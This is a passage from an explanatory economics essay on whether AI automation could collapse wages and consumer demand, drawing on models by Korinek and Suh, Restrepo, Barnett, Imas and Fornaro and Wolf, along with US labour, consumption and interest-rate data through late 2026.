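With the starting values in these simulations, wages fall to a little over a third of their initial level. In the baseline AGI scenario, output meanwhile grows by 18% a year. The timing is not very reliable, because Korinek and Suh chose illustrative values that let machines earn 50% a year before wear and tear once labour is no longer scarce. The order of events is more informative. Wages can collapse before AI does everything, and they can recover if some work always needs people. If society reserved enough jobs for humans, such as judge and priest, wages would keep growing even after machines could do everything.

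Restrepo (2025) reaches a gentler conclusion in *We Won't be Missed*, where total wages do not fall below their level before AGI. He ties wages to the cost of replacing a person with a computer. If a computer uses $30 of computing power to do an hour of an accountant's work, a firm should be willing to pay an accountant about $30 for that hour. He expects machines to take over all the work that limits growth, such as producing energy and food. People might keep some other work, such as hospitality, but it could not pay more than the cost of automating it. Computing power keeps growing in his model while the amount of human work does not, so the labour share tends to zero.

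Restrepo supports this last claim with a thought experiment. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things as they used to, they could earn their old wages there. In a competitive market, the AI economy must therefore pay workers at least as much in total. However, Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no computers, and his workers need no other equipment. Real workers use machines, vehicles and buildings, whose owners could find better uses for them in the AI economy. His result is therefore compatible with Korinek and Suh's, in which wages collapse to what people would earn with no machines at all.

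Total wages also do not show differences between workers. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects the change to be gradual. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21, equivalent to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. By those estimates, computing would stay scarce for a long time unless AI could do the same work with much less of it. If computing is plentiful and only the right software is missing, wages in an occupation could drop suddenly when the software arrives, and total wages could fall for a while.

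Restrepo's guarantee also depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) includes land and energy as well. Suppose that land receives a tenth of income in an economy that also uses labour and machines. If AI multiplies the effective number of workers by 1,000 and firms multiply their machines by 1,000, each effective worker has a thousandth as much land. Wages then halve unless technology improves.

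Barnett thinks that technological progress could more than offset this effect for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wages once had a natural floor, because when people could not afford food, some died and the shortage of workers pushed wages back up. AI workers need only energy, so competition with them could push pay below what a person needs to live.

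A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, so trade with AI benefits both sides even if AI is better at everything. Barnett accepts this but points out that it guarantees people some work, not a living wage. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He separates wages from human welfare, since people could live on dividends, government payments or charity. Restrepo argues that wages and land rents together would still rise, although this does not help a worker who owns no land.

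In Korinek and Suh's model, a similar shortage reverses wage growth even in the business-as-usual scenario. When a tenth of income goes to minerals or other fixed resources, wages peak after about 10 years. After 25 years, workers no longer earn a premium for being scarce, even though some tasks still need people.

The labour share need not fall to zero. Albrecht argues that this would take either machines that replace people perfectly in every task or a stock of capital that grows without limit. For capital to keep growing, savers would have to keep earning enough to cover depreciation plus the 3–5% a year that he assumes they want for waiting, however many machines already existed. The shortage of land that worries Barnett would eventually reduce that return, and fast progress would make equipment obsolete sooner. Both would limit the growth of capital, so its share of income could stop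 at 60% or 70%, and some income would go to landowners instead.

### American pay and jobs in late 2026

The labour share can fall without wages or employment falling. Between 1987 and 2017 the American labour share declined, but total pay per head grew. A smaller share still moves income to owners, who may spend less of it, and shrinks the base for taxes on wages.

Average pay can also mislead because, close to full automation, it can hold steady or rise in the remaining jobs while total labour income shrinks, as Edhan and Hellman (2026) show in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. For example, if a firm employs nine clerks at $40,000 each and a manager at $100,000, replacing the clerks with software raises average pay from $46,000 to $100,000 but cuts the payroll from $460,000 to $100,000.

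The American labour share, already at a record low in mid-2026, fell again in the third quarter, which means pay grew more slowly than the value of output. The decline began decades before modern AI, so although the latest fall is consistent with an effect of AI, the trend is not enough to determine how much AI has contributed.

Hourly pay also rose more slowly than prices, increasing 3% over the year to November while inflation was 3.7% (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). An hour's work therefore bought about 0.7% less than a year earlier. A burst of inflation can cause such a loss without any automation, because employers adjust pay only from time to time.

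Employment figures showed little sign of mass displacement. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and the number of unemployed people had fallen from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The labour force also shrank by about a million over the year, so the number of people with jobs barely changed.

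The survey offers little evidence that the workforce shrank because people gave up looking for work. The number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million, and only 328,000 people said they had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink a workforce. Carl Weinberg of the consultancy High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" and thought that firms were running out of people to hire. Rainey also noted that AI investment was helping to create manufacturing jobs, which rose by 13,000 in November. Building AI systems can therefore support employment for a time, even if the finished systems later replace workers.

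National averages can hide losses in particular groups. The Stanford estimate for young workers in exposed occupations comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed payroll records for millions of Americans. They compared workers within the same firms, so one employer's bad year cannot explain the gap. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay changed little. Employers seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer beginners. The estimate compares young people in exposed jobs with those in less exposed ones, so it does not show how many ended up without work, and some may have taken other jobs.

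In a 2025 study of 11 occupations in Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours about two years after ChatGPT's release. Both results can be right, since a firm can stop recruiting juniors without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. Both studies also predate the recent jump in AI's abilities, so they are only a limited guide to 2027.

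Layoff announcements get more attention than they deserve as a measure of job losses. American employers announced about 1.2 million job cuts in 2025, according to the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, and blamed AI for about 55,000 of them. In a typical month, they lay off or dismiss well over 1.5 million people and hire around 5 million. An announcement is a plan, which a firm may carry out over several years or partly by not replacing people who leave. The same firm may be hiring elsewhere, and the people it dismisses may find other jobs. Executives also have a motive to blame AI, because investors prefer that explanation to weak sales. However, Challenger's count misses firms that quietly stop hiring, which is how young workers seem to have lost out.

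Many economists think the risk is serious enough to prepare for before the data are clear. On 13 July 2026, Stanford University's digital economy lab published an open letter saying institutions "must act now", as ABC News (2026) reported in *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, along with some executives at AI companies. The four-sentence letter warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could displace workers on a large scale, though it also mentions major gains in living standards. It does not estimate how many jobs might be lost. The signatories want leaders to steer AI towards complementing people. In the task model, that means favouring technology that creates tasks for workers or makes them more productive over technology that only takes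 tasks away.

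## Whether owners' spending can replace workers' spending

Much of the money that firms save on wages goes to owners, so the effect on sales depends partly on how much of it they spend.

### What owners do with an extra dollar

In *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, a 2025 study for the Federal Reserve, Beach, Gamber and Moran used quarterly national data from 1964 to 2011 to estimate how American consumption changes with income and wealth. They estimated that an extra dollar of disposable income, excluding government transfers, raised spending by about 65 cents, while an extra dollar of wealth raised it by about 3.5 cents a year. Using data from 1989 onwards, they found that the effect of wealth depended on who held it. An extra dollar raised spending by 0.8 cents if it was held by the top fifth of households by income, compared with 7.5 cents if it was held by other households.

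The 65 cents that workers spend per dollar of wages can't be compared directly with the 0.8 cents that owners spend each year per dollar of wealth, because wages arrive every year and a dollar of wealth arrives once. If a firm permanently saves $1 a year on wages and keeps the money, and investors value its shares at 20 times annual profit, the shares gain $20. Owners in the top fifth then spend 20 × 0.8 = 16 cents more each year, while workers would have spent something like 65 cents. On these rough numbers, owners replace about a quarter of the lost spending.

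The 65 cents covers dividends and wages together, and the method can't separate them, so the figure doesn't show how much people spend from dividends alone. The estimates also come from national totals that move together for many reasons. For example, share prices and spending both rise when people expect good times.

Still, American consumer spending from 2012 to 2019 fits the idea that income going to owners holds back consumption. It ran about 4.5% below what its earlier relationship with income and wealth implied. Beach and her co-authors attribute 89% of the shortfall to the growing concentration of wealth, mostly shares, among high-income households. But unemployment fell to about 3.5% by the end of that period, so other spending, helped by very low interest rates, eventually made up the difference.

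Economists have asked since the 1950s whether the rich save a larger share of their income, with mixed results. *Do the Rich Really Save More?* (Volz, Llanes and Thompson, 2025) compares households' wealth with their lifetime earnings and finds that the ratio rises steeply only in the top few deciles of earners. Part of that rise comes from gains in the value of shares and houses rather than from money set aside, but a smaller rise remains when those gains are removed. A comfortable professional family may therefore spend about the same share of its income as an average one, and the difference that matters for demand may lie with a fairly small group at the top.

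### The top tenth's share of consumer spending

Rich households already do a lot of America's spending, but estimates of how much differ by a factor of two. Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm, estimated that the top tenth of earners accounted for 49.2% of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, a figure that Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) helped publicize. After allowing for taxes, Moody's now puts the share at 45.8% for 2025, according to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026). A Bureau of Labor Statistics survey that asks households what they buy puts it at 22.9% for 2024. With total consumer spending of about $21 trillion a year, the two estimates amount to roughly $10 trillion and $5 trillion.

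| Estimate | Method | Top tenth | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics | Income minus estimated saving | 45.8% (2025) | 57.2% (2020s average) |
| BLS survey | Households report their purchases | 22.9% (2024) | 38.3% (2020s average) |
| Government prototype | Survey answers scaled up to the national accounts | 25.7% (2023) | not given here |

Moody's infers spending rather than observing it. *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026) explains that Moody's estimates each income group's saving from Federal Reserve data on what people own and how those holdings change, subtracts that saving from disposable income, and counts the remainder as spending. Any error in estimated saving therefore causes an error in estimated spending.

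The economist Antoine Levy objects that the top tenth receives only 30–37% of disposable income. Households overall spend about 96% of their disposable income, so the top tenth would have to spend 1.2 to 1.5 times its income to account for 45.8% of spending. Some very rich people do that by borrowing against their shares, but the top tenth as a whole probably doesn't. Mark Zandi, who produces the Moody's figures, says he is surer of the upward trend than of the level.

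The survey probably errs the other way, by missing spending at the top. The richest households are the most reluctant to answer, and people forget purchases such as alcohol and subscriptions. The survey captures less than 60% of the consumption in the national accounts, partly because it excludes employer-paid health care, among other things. It also shows the top fifth receiving 47% of income, while a Federal Reserve survey designed to reach the wealthy shows 60%. The prototype scales the answers up to the national totals, but this doesn't correct the survey's weak coverage of the richest households. The prototype also shows no upward trend, since the top tenth's share was 26.3% in 2000.

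The true share is probably somewhere in between. Citrini's memo put it at more than half, above even the figure that Moody's has abandoned. More importantly, these estimates rank households by income from any source, and many in the top tenth are surgeons, lawyers and software engineers who live on salaries. If AI replaced highly paid office workers, much of the top tenth's spending would be at risk, so a large share for the top tenth doesn't show that owners alone could sustain demand.

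In *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, Hoham and Yang used a variant of the Moody's method and found that the top fifth's share of consumption rose from 53% in the 1990s to 57% in the 2020s. They then simulated mild shocks to two versions of the American economy, one with the 1998 distribution of income and wealth and one with the 2022 distribution. When unemployment rose from 4% to 6%, total consumption fell slightly less in the more concentrated 2022 version, because more of its spending depended on returns to wealth. When those returns dropped to zero for a year, consumption fell slightly more in that version. The differences were small, but the simulations covered shocks lasting about a year, not a permanent loss of wages.

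### Imas's model of a collapse in demand

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, uses a simple model to examine a larger shift. On an island, 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners, who each eat 10 of each a day and want no more. When nets start to work by themselves, the fishers move to the coconut groves, and everybody can be better off because fish are cheap. When a machine replaces the coconut pickers too, the workers have no other jobs to move to and no income. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200.

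In the model, households spend a baseline amount, B, whatever their income, plus a part of each dollar they earn. Workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 20. If s is the labour share, the average marginal propensity to consume, m, is

m = 0.90 × s + 0.20 × (1 − s)

Total consumption is then B + mY, where Y is output. Imas at first leaves out investment and government, so firms produce only what consumers buy and Y = B + mY. Rearranging gives

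Y = B / (1 − m)

With a labour share of 0.60, the average propensity to consume, m, is 0.62. With baseline consumption of 38, output is 38 / 0.38 = 100. Now suppose AI cuts the labour share to 0.05 and prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise baseline consumption, but only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. m drops to 0.235, and output falls to 40 / 0.765, or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

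Output falls because, with no investment, nobody borrows and spends what the owners save. To keep output at 100 with the same baseline of 40, owners would have to spend about 58 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20.

The outcome depends heavily on how much baseline consumption rises. Imas's equation gives the labour share below which output falls short of its original 100:

| Baseline consumption after automation | Output falls if the labour share drops below |
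|---|---|
| 38 (no change) | 60% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 47.5 | 46% |
| 57 | 33% |
| 80 | never |

Imas says that the labour share would have to collapse for output to shrink, but that is true only if baseline consumption rises a great deal. With his own baseline figure of 40, a drop in the labour share from 60% to 50% cuts output by 11%. Citadel, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026), similarly argues that a lasting fall in demand requires near-total replacement of labour, no government response and negligible extra investment. In the equation, output can fall without near-total replacement. It falls mainly because the equation leaves out investment, and real economies do invest. The American labour share has been falling for decades while output has grown, which could not happen if the equation described the whole economy.

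Adding investment does not necessarily prevent output from falling. In Imas's second version, firms invest 15% of output before AI arrives. His result follows if baseline consumption is 23, so that output is 23 / (1 − 0.62 − 0.15) = 100. After the labour share collapses, output is 23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15), or about 37. Output falls further than in the first version because firms invest in proportion to their sales, so investment falls too. Keeping output at 100 would require investment to be more than half of output. Imas assumes that interest rates cannot fall far enough to raise investment to that level.

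The model also leaves it unclear who buys the baseline goods. When output is 52 and the labour share is 5%, workers earn less than 3 in total. Baseline consumption is still 40 because it doesn't depend on income, so either owners do nearly all of it or workers live on savings, loans or benefits that the model leaves out.

Imas himself thinks the economy is unlikely to shrink. He expects the labour share to fall gradually, because people will keep an advantage in work that needs physical presence, trust or a legally responsible person. He doubts that owners would run out of things to buy, and he expects that governments would step in with social insurance or a publicly owned investment fund before output fell. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he added that a collapse would require both a hard limit on what rich people want and savings that never turn into investment. He does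 expect growth to be slower than forecasts based only on productive capacity suggest.

He also describes the opposite danger, that an economy saves too little. In *Robots Are Us*, the economist Seth Benzell and colleagues model workers who save for retirement out of their wages. As software lasts longer, firms need fewer programmers, pay falls, and the young have less to save, which leaves less money for new equipment. In one simulation, national income rises 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, with the capital stock down 65%. If owners spent everything, they would keep shops busy now but could leave the next generation poorer.

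### Whether people run out of things to buy

Imas supports the idea of satiation with the history of lighting. By the 1990s the real price of artificial light was about 40,000 times lower than in 1800, yet people didn't use 40,000 times more of it. *Seven centuries of energy services* reports that in Britain between 1800 and 2000, the cost of light fell to less than a three-thousandth of its old level and use per person rose 6,500-fold. So spending on light per person roughly doubled at most, while income per person rose 15-fold. People kept wanting more light for two centuries, but they spent a much smaller share of their income on it.

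People spent the money they no longer needed for light on other things. Diego Comin and colleagues found that as people grow richer, they spend relatively more on services such as health and education and relatively less on food and manufactured goods (Dartmouth, *New Study Finds That Income, Not Prices, Drives the Economy*, 2021). Imas lists air conditioning, foreign travel and video games among the wants that earlier generations never imagined, and he thinks AI could add life extension. Total demand would collapse only if owners tired of everything at once, including things that don't exist yet.

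Owners might also tire of machine-made goods and pay people instead. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that buyers value partly because a person provides them. In one of his experiments, people paid much more for a unique art print by a human than for one by an AI. When there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its value, while the AI print kept its value.

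Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, works through the consequences in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, so this person has just a mild taste for human company. Prices follow the value of the last unit bought. If there is one unit of human services per person, they take 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. Owners who have had enough of machine-made goods would then support wages instead of starving the economy of demand.

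Trammell doubts that this will happen in the long run. People may never get enough of some things that machines could provide, such as extra years of life, or charity for those who care about it. Services provided by people also take up the buyer's time. Someone who spends an evening at a play gives up other entertainment that might by then be far better, so some people would turn down the play even if it were free. Arts, entertainment and recreation currently make up 1.1% of American GDP, and the pay of workers in the sector makes up less than 0.6%.

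Serving the rich is already a distinct line of work, which the think tank Brookings calls "wealth work". Brookings finds these jobs clustered where rich people live or take holidays, such as New York, San Francisco and Hilton Head in South Carolina. The workers in these jobs are far more likely than average to be women and Hispanic. If owners' spending replaced workers' spending, jobs might move to such places, and a town that lost its offices would not necessarily gain any of those jobs.

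The very richest are a harder case because they spend little of their wealth. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but leaves most of his fortune in Meta, which uses its profits to build data centres. That money returns to the economy as investment rather than consumer spending.

### Weak demand and unequal consumption

When a bakery sells fewer loaves than it can make, any extra customer raises its sales, even a rich visitor buying for a party, and the bakery can feed hungry people without taking bread from anyone else. Another bakery might sell every loaf it can make, mostly to a few households, while many poor families go short. Those families could eat more only if others ate less or the bakery expanded.

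The first bakery faces weak demand, and the second serves a town with unequal consumption. Arguments about automation often treat these two problems as one. When Ford asks who will buy the products, he is worried about weak demand. Luxury spending by owners would resolve that worry, but it wouldn't help a family that can't afford the products. An economy can also have both problems, as Imas's does after the labour share collapses.

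Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models the second problem without the first. Households are high-skilled or low-skilled, can move between the two groups, and save because they cannot insure against losing income. Prices adjust until everything produced is sold, so demand never falls short. He compares the economy before automation with the state it eventually settles into afterward.

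| | Before automation | After, if AI is highly productive |
|---|---|---|
| Total consumption | 1.246 | 1.474 |
| Average consumption, low-skilled with little wealth | 0.844 | 0.702 |
| Average consumption, high-skilled with little wealth | 1.051 | 1.129 |

Total consumption rises by 18%, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17% less. They lose about a quarter of their labour income and own too little capital for profits to make up the loss.

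Under harsher assumptions total consumption halves, to 0.609, again without weak demand. Under these assumptions, automation makes old equipment obsolete so quickly that replacing it takes 36% of output instead of 11%, and it pushes people into low-skilled work. Bayraktar chose them as a stress test, and the result depends heavily on them. If automation instead helped people move into skilled work, consumption at the same level of automation would be 1.162.

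He places the current American economy close to the boundary between the two scenarios, slightly on the bad side. This conclusion deserves little weight because it combines the Federal Reserve's estimates of spending out of wealth with assumed figures for what workers gain and lose from AI, and a small change in either would reverse it.

Simpler indicators suggest that consumer demand in America was not weak in late 2026. Weak demand usually brings high unemployment and low inflation, and November's figures showed neither. Unequal consumption is harder to rule out. Moody's estimated in June that spending by the bottom 80% had grown at 4.5% since the pandemic, barely ahead of inflation at 3.9% (Fortune, 2026). Data from a panel of 200,000 households show a smaller divide, according to Horwich, with retail spending up 29% since 2020 for the lowest-income third and 36% for the highest. Neither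 source identifies households that have lost work to automation, so those households' spending could be falling without showing up in the figures.

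## Whether investment and lower interest rates can fill the gap

Owners who spend little of an extra dollar usually lend or invest the rest, and somebody else may then spend it. If a firm borrows an owner's savings to build a warehouse, the builders earn the money that shops have lost. This is why many economists doubt that automation could cause a lasting shortage of buyers. Their argument depends on interest rates and on firms finding something worth building.

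### Say's law

Suppose automation moves $100 a year from workers, who would have spent $90 of it, to owners, who spend $40. Shops lose $50 of sales, and savers have $50 more to lend, so lenders have to accept lower interest. A warehouse that should earn 4% a year isn't worth building with a loan at 5%, but it is at 3%. On the classical view, interest rates keep falling until firms have borrowed and spent the extra $50. Workers are poorer, and the economy produces fewer restaurant meals and more warehouses, but everything it produces is still sold.

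People usually sum up Say's view as "supply creates its own demand", a phrase Keynes made famous. The phrase combines an accounting claim, that selling a loaf creates income equal to its price, with a behavioural claim, that somebody will spend all of that income.

The economist Laurence Kotlikoff explains the difference in Advisorpedia's *When Supply Outruns Demand*. Joe makes shoes and Sally makes pizza. If they swap, each supplies as much value as they buy. If they don't, Joe is stuck with his shoes, and an accountant can say that he "demanded" them himself. Kotlikoff calls this a tautology, and it is like counting unsold loaves as the bakery's investment. He finds more substance in the idea that making something useful to others gives them a reason to make something for you. But if Joe and Sally each doubt that the other will buy, both may pick wild berries instead. Their accounts would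 still balance, but both would be poorer than they needed to be.

Saving makes it harder to coordinate production with future demand. Keynes pointed out that a person who skips dinner today doesn't place an order for dinner next week, so the restaurant loses a sale and learns nothing about future demand. In the classical argument, a falling interest rate solves this problem by leading someone else to spend now. The natural interest rate is the rate, after inflation, at which total spending just matches potential output. If actual rates stay above it, firms borrow too little and the economy produces less than it could.

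Central banks cannot cut short-term rates much below zero because people can hold cash instead, which pays no interest. This limit is called the lower bound. Inflation gives central banks some extra room, since a nominal rate of zero with 2% inflation is a real rate of −2%. If the natural rate is −3%, a real rate of −2% is still too high.

Firms also need profitable projects. If falling wages lead them to expect fewer customers, the return on a new warehouse drops, and a cheaper loan may not make up for it. But automation raises the return on some projects, because machines that can do more tasks are worth more. So Say's law could fail if interest rates can't fall far enough, or if poor sales prospects reduce investment more than cheap credit increases it.

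### Investment that serves few consumers

An economy can run for a long time with a low share of consumption. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which households consume 60 and firms invest 40. If output and consumption both grow by 3% a year, investment can stay at 40% of output indefinitely. If consumption instead stays at 60, investment has to absorb all the growth. After about 24 years output doubles to 200, and investment must then be 140, or 70% of output.

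Investment could in principle fill the gap in consumer demand. Robots could build power stations that supply factories that make robots. But the owners would have to keep paying for equipment whose only use is to make more equipment. They might do so because they expect to consume much more later, or because they value the wealth itself. If they lost both reasons, orders for equipment would collapse.

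China is the nearest real example. Lu (2026), in *Scale and Utilization of China's Public Sector Resources*, links the country's strong supply and weak demand to how the state uses its resources, which equalled about 48% of GDP in 2023. Governments trying to catch up with richer countries have long concentrated those resources on production. The economist Wang Xiaolu is more critical, arguing in *Why More Stimulus Has Meant Weaker Demand in China* that years of loose money and state investment have weakened consumption and left the country with too many factories.

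China's experience shows that investment can sustain decades of fast growth, but also that cheap credit can lead to overcapacity. It is an imperfect guide to automation because the state directs much of the investment and would keep building when a private firm might stop. China also exports much of what its households don't buy, which the world as a whole cannot do.

### Fornaro and Wolf's model of an AI slump

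*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) presents a model in which automation can lead to either a boom or a slump. As in the task model, machines do a share J of tasks and their owners receive that share of income. Workers spend everything they earn. The richest tenth of households own all the machines, earn no wages, and value holding wealth as well as consuming, so they save more of each extra dollar as they get richer. Dollar wages adjust slowly, so a fall in spending can cause unemployment.

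In Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example, J rises from 0.40 to 0.43 over a few years. If the economy stays at full employment and firms build the extra machines, output ends up 10% higher. Fornaro and Wolf first suppose that the central bank keeps the real interest rate at 5.5%.

If output starts at 100 and owners receive 40, they consume about 11 and spend 29 on replacing worn-out equipment. Their desired spending depends on their wealth and the interest rate, so it stays at 40 if neither changes. Workers spend exactly what they earn and cannot make up for any shortfall, so total sales must settle at the level where owners' income is still 40. Owners now receive 43% of output, so output falls 7%, to 40/0.43, or about 93. In general, the owners' share J times output Y stays constant.

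The values in the example also imply how spending is divided in the long run, measured against starting output of 100:

| | Before AI | Interest rate held fixed | Full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' consumption | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Owners' consumption | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Investment | 29 | 29 | 36 |
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |

In the slump, workers bear the whole loss. Their income falls by about 12%, because they receive a smaller share of a smaller total, and demand for their labor falls by about 13%. Firms invest no more than before, because the prospect of lower sales cancels out the gain from automating. Without the extra machines, potential output rises by less than 1% instead of 10%, so unemployment alone would understate the harm from the slump.

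Each firm still has a good reason to automate. In the example, the newly automated tasks cost about 30% more when done by workers than by machines. A firm that switches to machines cuts its price and sells about 21% more, even in the slump, while firms that don't switch sell 7–8% less. If machines saved less than about 7%, the firms that switched would lose sales too. Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity, because firms' efforts to raise their own sales reduce total sales.

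Several assumptions make the slump deeper than it would be in practice. The model assumes that people spend all of any extra income, but Beach and colleagues estimated that Americans spend about 65 cents of each extra dollar. The model also has no unemployment benefits or income tax, which soften real recessions. Most importantly, a central bank would cut interest rates as unemployment rose. Fornaro and Wolf call their numbers "highly speculative" and say that they are not predicting a slump. They also leave out the possibility that AI permanently speeds up growth, which would encourage firms to invest and owners to consume.

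### What a central bank could do about it

If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same technology causes a boom. Workers' share of income still falls to 57%, but 57% of a total income of 110 gives them about 4.5% more than before. Roughly two-thirds of the extra output goes into investment. The classical reply holds in this version, since investment fills the gap while consumers still buy about two-thirds of output.

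The boom takes time to reach workers. Their share of income falls quickly, but firms need years to build the machines that raise output, so consumption drops at first. Machines also take over tasks before productivity has risen much, so employers will hire everyone only if the real wage falls, by a little over 2% in the first year of the example. Workers rarely accept a cut in dollar pay, so the real wage falls through higher prices instead. If the central bank prevented this inflation, some workers would be unemployed.

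This contradicts a common view that AI must lower inflation because it makes production cheaper. Kevin Warsh, whom Fornaro and Wolf described in April 2026 as possibly the next chair of the Federal Reserve, had argued for it. The model includes both effects, and prices fall if the productivity gain is large enough. The inflation comes from technologies that replace workers without saving much money.

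Investment raises the natural rate while firms are building. The central bank's second problem comes once they finish, when workers' smaller share of income holds down consumption and the natural rate falls below where it started. With the example's values, the return on machines settles at about 4.7% instead of 5.5%. Owners accept about 5 percentage points less on safe bonds, which are easier to sell, so the natural rate on bonds falls from 0.5% to roughly −0.4%.

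Fornaro and Wolf assume that the central bank cannot set a real rate below zero. In their example, the real rate therefore stays less than half a point above the natural rate, yet output rises only about 2% instead of 10%. This result depends heavily on where the lower bound lies. If people expected inflation of 2%, a central bank could bring the real rate down to about −2%, and the rate in the example would never reach the bound. A larger fall in the labour share could still push it to the bound. Fornaro and Wolf suggest combining interest rate cuts with an employment subsidy, which would raise workers' income and lower firms' costs.

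### The labour share and interest rates in the data

If automation lowers the natural rate by cutting workers' share of income, the two should fall together, and they have. Cho and Williams (2026), in *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus*, a post on a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, show that both have declined markedly in the United States over the past quarter century. R* is economists' usual symbol for the natural rate. Using data from 1970 to 2025, they model the labour share as moving towards a trend that depends on it:

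S* = αR* + θ

S* is the trend labour share, α measures how strongly it responds to the natural rate, and θ is a constant. Each quarter, the actual labour share moves part of the way towards the trend. If it started 4 points above trend and closed a tenth of the gap each quarter, it would fall by 0.4 points in the first quarter and 0.36 in the second.

Fornaro and Wolf cite this correlation in support of their model, but the equation puts cause and effect the other way round. Cho and Williams interpret their results as showing that economic changes which lower the natural rate also lower the labour share. A third factor, such as firms gaining the power to charge higher prices, could also lower both. The correlation is a reason to take the link seriously, but it can't show how much automation would reduce interest rates.

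Central banks may have little room to cut rates. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, estimates that the natural rate for rich countries has fallen by about 5 percentage points since 1970, and puts it at about 0.6% in 2025, with a plausible range of 0% to 1.2%. This is close to the 0.5% from which the interest rate falls to the lower bound in Fornaro and Wolf's model. Rachel's model leaves out rising inequality, which other economists think may have lowered the natural rate by around a percentage point over 30 years.

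In the same study, however, an AI-driven growth boom raises the natural rate by about a percentage point over several years. Long-term real interest rates in the bond market were already above Rachel's central estimate in 2025, so investors may have been expecting something like this. In *Are Financial Markets Good Predictors of R‑Star?*, Cho and Williams (2025) warn against relying on bond prices, because they found that these added no information about future real rates beyond what economists' models already provided. They concluded that the era of low natural rates had probably not ended.

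### The AI investment boom and Citadel's reply

AI has greatly increased investment so far. Simone Lenzu of the New York Fed reports in Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) that the major AI companies committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025, about 1% of American GDP. A one-point shift of GDP from workers to owners would be about $310 billion a year. If owners spend around 50 cents less of each dollar than workers do, as Beach and colleagues' estimates roughly suggest, consumption would fall by about $155 billion. Extra investment of $300 billion could therefore offset almost a two-point fall in the labour share.

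*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the support that AI investment gives to demand as exceptional, but finds that it adds less to GDP growth than the investment totals suggest because the United States imports a large share of the hardware. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, believes that rising share prices have done more than AI investment to support spending, and he considers both fragile.

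Companies are also borrowing more to pay for the boom. Until recently they used their own profits, but in the third quarter of 2025 the largest American technology firms spent more on investment than they earned from operations, and they raised over $100 billion of new debt. In a sense, this is the classical mechanism, in which companies borrow other people's savings and spend them. The spending also relies on returns that have not yet arrived. Lenzu compares the boom with the 1990s, when Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, was right that computers were raising productivity, but share prices crashed anyway.

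In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Citadel Securities' reply to Citrini, Flight (2026) argued that demand would fall lastingly only if investment was weak, governments were inactive and automation replaced nearly all labour. Fornaro and Wolf's example supports his points about investment and policy more than his point about labour. The slump in their example does require a passive central bank and no extra investment, and it disappears when the central bank acts, as long as interest rates can fall far enough. But a three-point change in income shares is enough to cause it.

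The evidence up to late 2026 looks more like the boom than the slump. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared, notes that the labour share has been falling while unemployment is low, which was unusual before 2000. He quotes figures showing that hourly wages have risen 3% after inflation since the end of 2019, while profits have risen 50%. Prices also rose faster than pay in November, which fits the early years of Fornaro and Wolf's boom. But tariffs and the cost of energy and computer chips could explain much of that inflation, and the boom would look much the same whether or not the lower bound on interest rates became a problem later.

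### "Ghost GDP" and the speed of money

Another argument is that demand is already weakening because money changes hands less often. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, defines Citrini's phrase "Ghost GDP" as the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of total pay. Ghost GDP can exist under this definition, unlike output that nobody receives as income, but it only measures how fast the labour share is falling.

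Chen then connects it to the velocity of money, which is GDP divided by the amount of money in the economy. Suppose that workers spend a fraction c of their income and owners spend 1 − c. If s is the labour share and there are no government transfers, Chen's formula for velocity is

V = V₀ × [c × s + (1 − c) × (1 − s)]

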